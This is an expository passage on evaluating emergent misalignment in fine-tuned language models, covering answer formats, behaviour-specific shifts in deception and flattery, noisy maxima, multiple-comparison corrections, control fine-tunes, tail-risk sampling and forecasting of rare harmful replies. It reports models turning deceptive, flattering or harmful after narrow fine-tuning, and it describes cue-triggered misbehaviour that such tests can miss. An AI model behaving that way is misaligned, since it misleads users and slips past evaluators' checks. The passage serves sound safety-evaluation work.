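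The answer format a question asks for matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and scored its answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The mean score across the eight standard questions, each asked in three formats, fell from 99.7 to 92.9. On the question about making a quick buck, the score fell from 100 to 73.7 when the model had to fill in a template, but only from 98.2 to 96.6 when it had to answer in JSON.

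Zhang and colleagues then tested whether they could predict such differences from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They projected the activations for each prompt onto 150 random directions, squared the results and fitted a linear model to the scores after fine-tuning. The prompts were 320 harmful requests and 1,414 ordinary user questions, and the models were fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. On prompts left out of the fit, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance in scores. Guessing the mean score for every prompt gave a typical error of 24 to 26.5 points, and the predictions reduced this error by 3.2 to 7.6 points.

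The original model's activations help predict which questions the fine-tuned model will answer badly, but not well enough to replace testing. The predictions are also of the score after fine-tuning, not how much the score changed, so a prediction can count as a success when the original model already answered the question badly. The linear model has to be fitted to scores from the fine-tuned model. After scoring a few hundred questions, a developer could use it to choose more to test, but the study doesn't show that it would work for a new fine-tune.

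Similar averages can also come from different kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b^{\text{new}} - r_b^{\text{old}}}{1 - r_b^{\text{old}}},$$

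where $r_b$ is the rate of behaviour $b$. They found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. These pairs also had similar average shifts across the eight behaviours, with a median difference of 0.041. But the median gap on the behaviour where they differed most was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers measured one model twice on different samples of test items.

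Models trained on incorrect mathematics had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31. This is an increase of only roughly 9 to 17 percentage points, because between 46% and 70% of the original models' answers on the deception test already counted as deceptive. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the gaps between models may be due to the random seed.

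### Noisy extremes

Extreme values are noisier than averages, and selecting them makes them look worse than they are. Suppose every prompt has the same true drift of 0.01 nats, but each measurement depends on the sampled reply, which adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The mean of the worst 1% of 1,000 prompts will then be about 0.023, more than twice the true value.

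The prompts with the highest drift should be measured again on new replies to separate real changes from noise. Prompts selected because of noise will fall back to about 0.01 on average, while a prompt with a true drift of 0.5 will stay near 0.5.

Maxima also grow with the number of prompts. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 100 values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9. Two maxima are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of prompts.

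Zhang and colleagues found that maxima were noisy when they compared training schedules. They looked for runs that had learned the risky financial advice better than another run but still gave more harmless answers, and recorded the largest such advantage. It was 18.8 points with 24 general questions but only 4.1 with 200, so most of the apparent advantage came from having too few questions.

### False alarms across many groups

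Splitting the results into groups creates another problem. If a developer tests 50 independent groups and flags any whose drift would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, a harmless model will trigger 2.5 false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups. With 50 groups, each is tested at 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$ if the groups are independent. If they are not independent, the chance is still at most 5%.

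This makes real shifts harder to detect. In a one-sided test, a group's drift must be 3.1 standard errors above the background instead of 1.6. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the same shift, the developer needs about 2.5 times as many prompts in every group. A few groups chosen in advance, such as code, medical advice and tool use, are therefore better than hundreds of narrow ones. Domingues and colleagues also dropped any behaviour with fewer than 100 usable test items.

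### A baseline from harmless fine-tunes

These tests need a figure for normal drift, which has to come from harmless fine-tunes. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The average shift in deception was 0.43 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.11 for the controls. For flattery, the figures were 0.13 and 0.00. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the shifts, because the two kinds of model differed only in their training answers.

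A developer who doesn't know which answers are bad cannot build a control this exact. The nearest substitute is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on trusted data of similar size, style and length, and compare the drift on each group of prompts between the two runs. Drift on coding prompts may be 0.05 nats after any fine-tuning on code, in which case a drift of 0.06 nats is unremarkable.

Several control runs can also solve the problem of comparing multiple groups. Suppose the developer trains 19 harmless models and records the largest group drift in each. If the model under test is no different from them, the chance that its largest group drift exceeds all 19 is 1 in 20, however many groups there are. The drawback is that this method requires 19 extra training runs.

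### How many replies, and to how many questions

A result of zero bad replies also needs a margin of error. If a model gives bad replies to a question at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in 100 samples is $(1-p)^{100}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 2.95%, so seeing none is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

Asking eight questions 100 times each produces 800 replies. If none is bad, the average rate on those eight questions is probably below 0.4%, but the sample covers only eight contexts. If the questions are drawn at random and a share $w$ of all contexts triggers bad behaviour, the chance of missing every such context is $(1-w)^8$. This chance is 5% when $w$ is 31%, so almost a third of contexts could be affected without the test including any of them.

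Spreading the 800 replies over 800 different prompts covers many more contexts. If an affected context always produced a bad reply, a clean result would put $w$ below 0.4%. If it produced one only 8.7% of the time, as with the fishing trip, the limit would be about 4.3%, far below 31%.

Sampling many replies to each prompt can reveal bad replies that are very rare even in a context that allows them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

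To reduce the cost, they sample from an altered version $q$ of the model, with its activations pushed towards harmful replies, and then correct for the alteration. For a prompt $c$ and sampled replies $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the estimated probability of harm is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $p$ is the model under test and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a reply. With this method, called importance sampling, 500 samples can be enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

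Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but for the worst rewording it was 19%. Even a precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor predictor of the probability for a close paraphrase.

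### Forecasting from the largest risks

A developer may want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the highest risks in a small test. For each query, they estimate the probability $p$ that it elicits a particular bad behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the value that only 1 in $n$ queries exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

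$$-\log Q(n) = c\, n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. They convert each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 produces a behaviour with a probability $Q$ of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 produces it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This means $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, it should be 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000. The last value corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, so a behaviour that almost never appears in testing could appear in about 1 of 60 replies to the worst query.

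Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. For one fixed harmful answer per substance, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72%. These errors are large, but the probabilities span many orders of magnitude.

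The method rests on several assumptions:

- The test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in real use.
- The test is large enough for its ten highest scores to show the shape of the extreme tail.
- That shape continues unchanged at larger scales. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, not billions of queries.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case, using their sampled estimates instead of a fixed answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second part had a paraphrase in the first, and predicting risks for new kinds of request would be harder.

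Conditional misbehaviour can violate the second and third assumptions. If none of the test queries contains the cue, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the fitted line describes how risk grows among those. The cue may raise the risk abruptly from nearly zero to 20%, a jump the ordinary scores would not predict. The forecast also requires a named behaviour, as a trait panel does. Per-prompt drift values could in principle replace the probabilities if the formula for the tail were changed, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.
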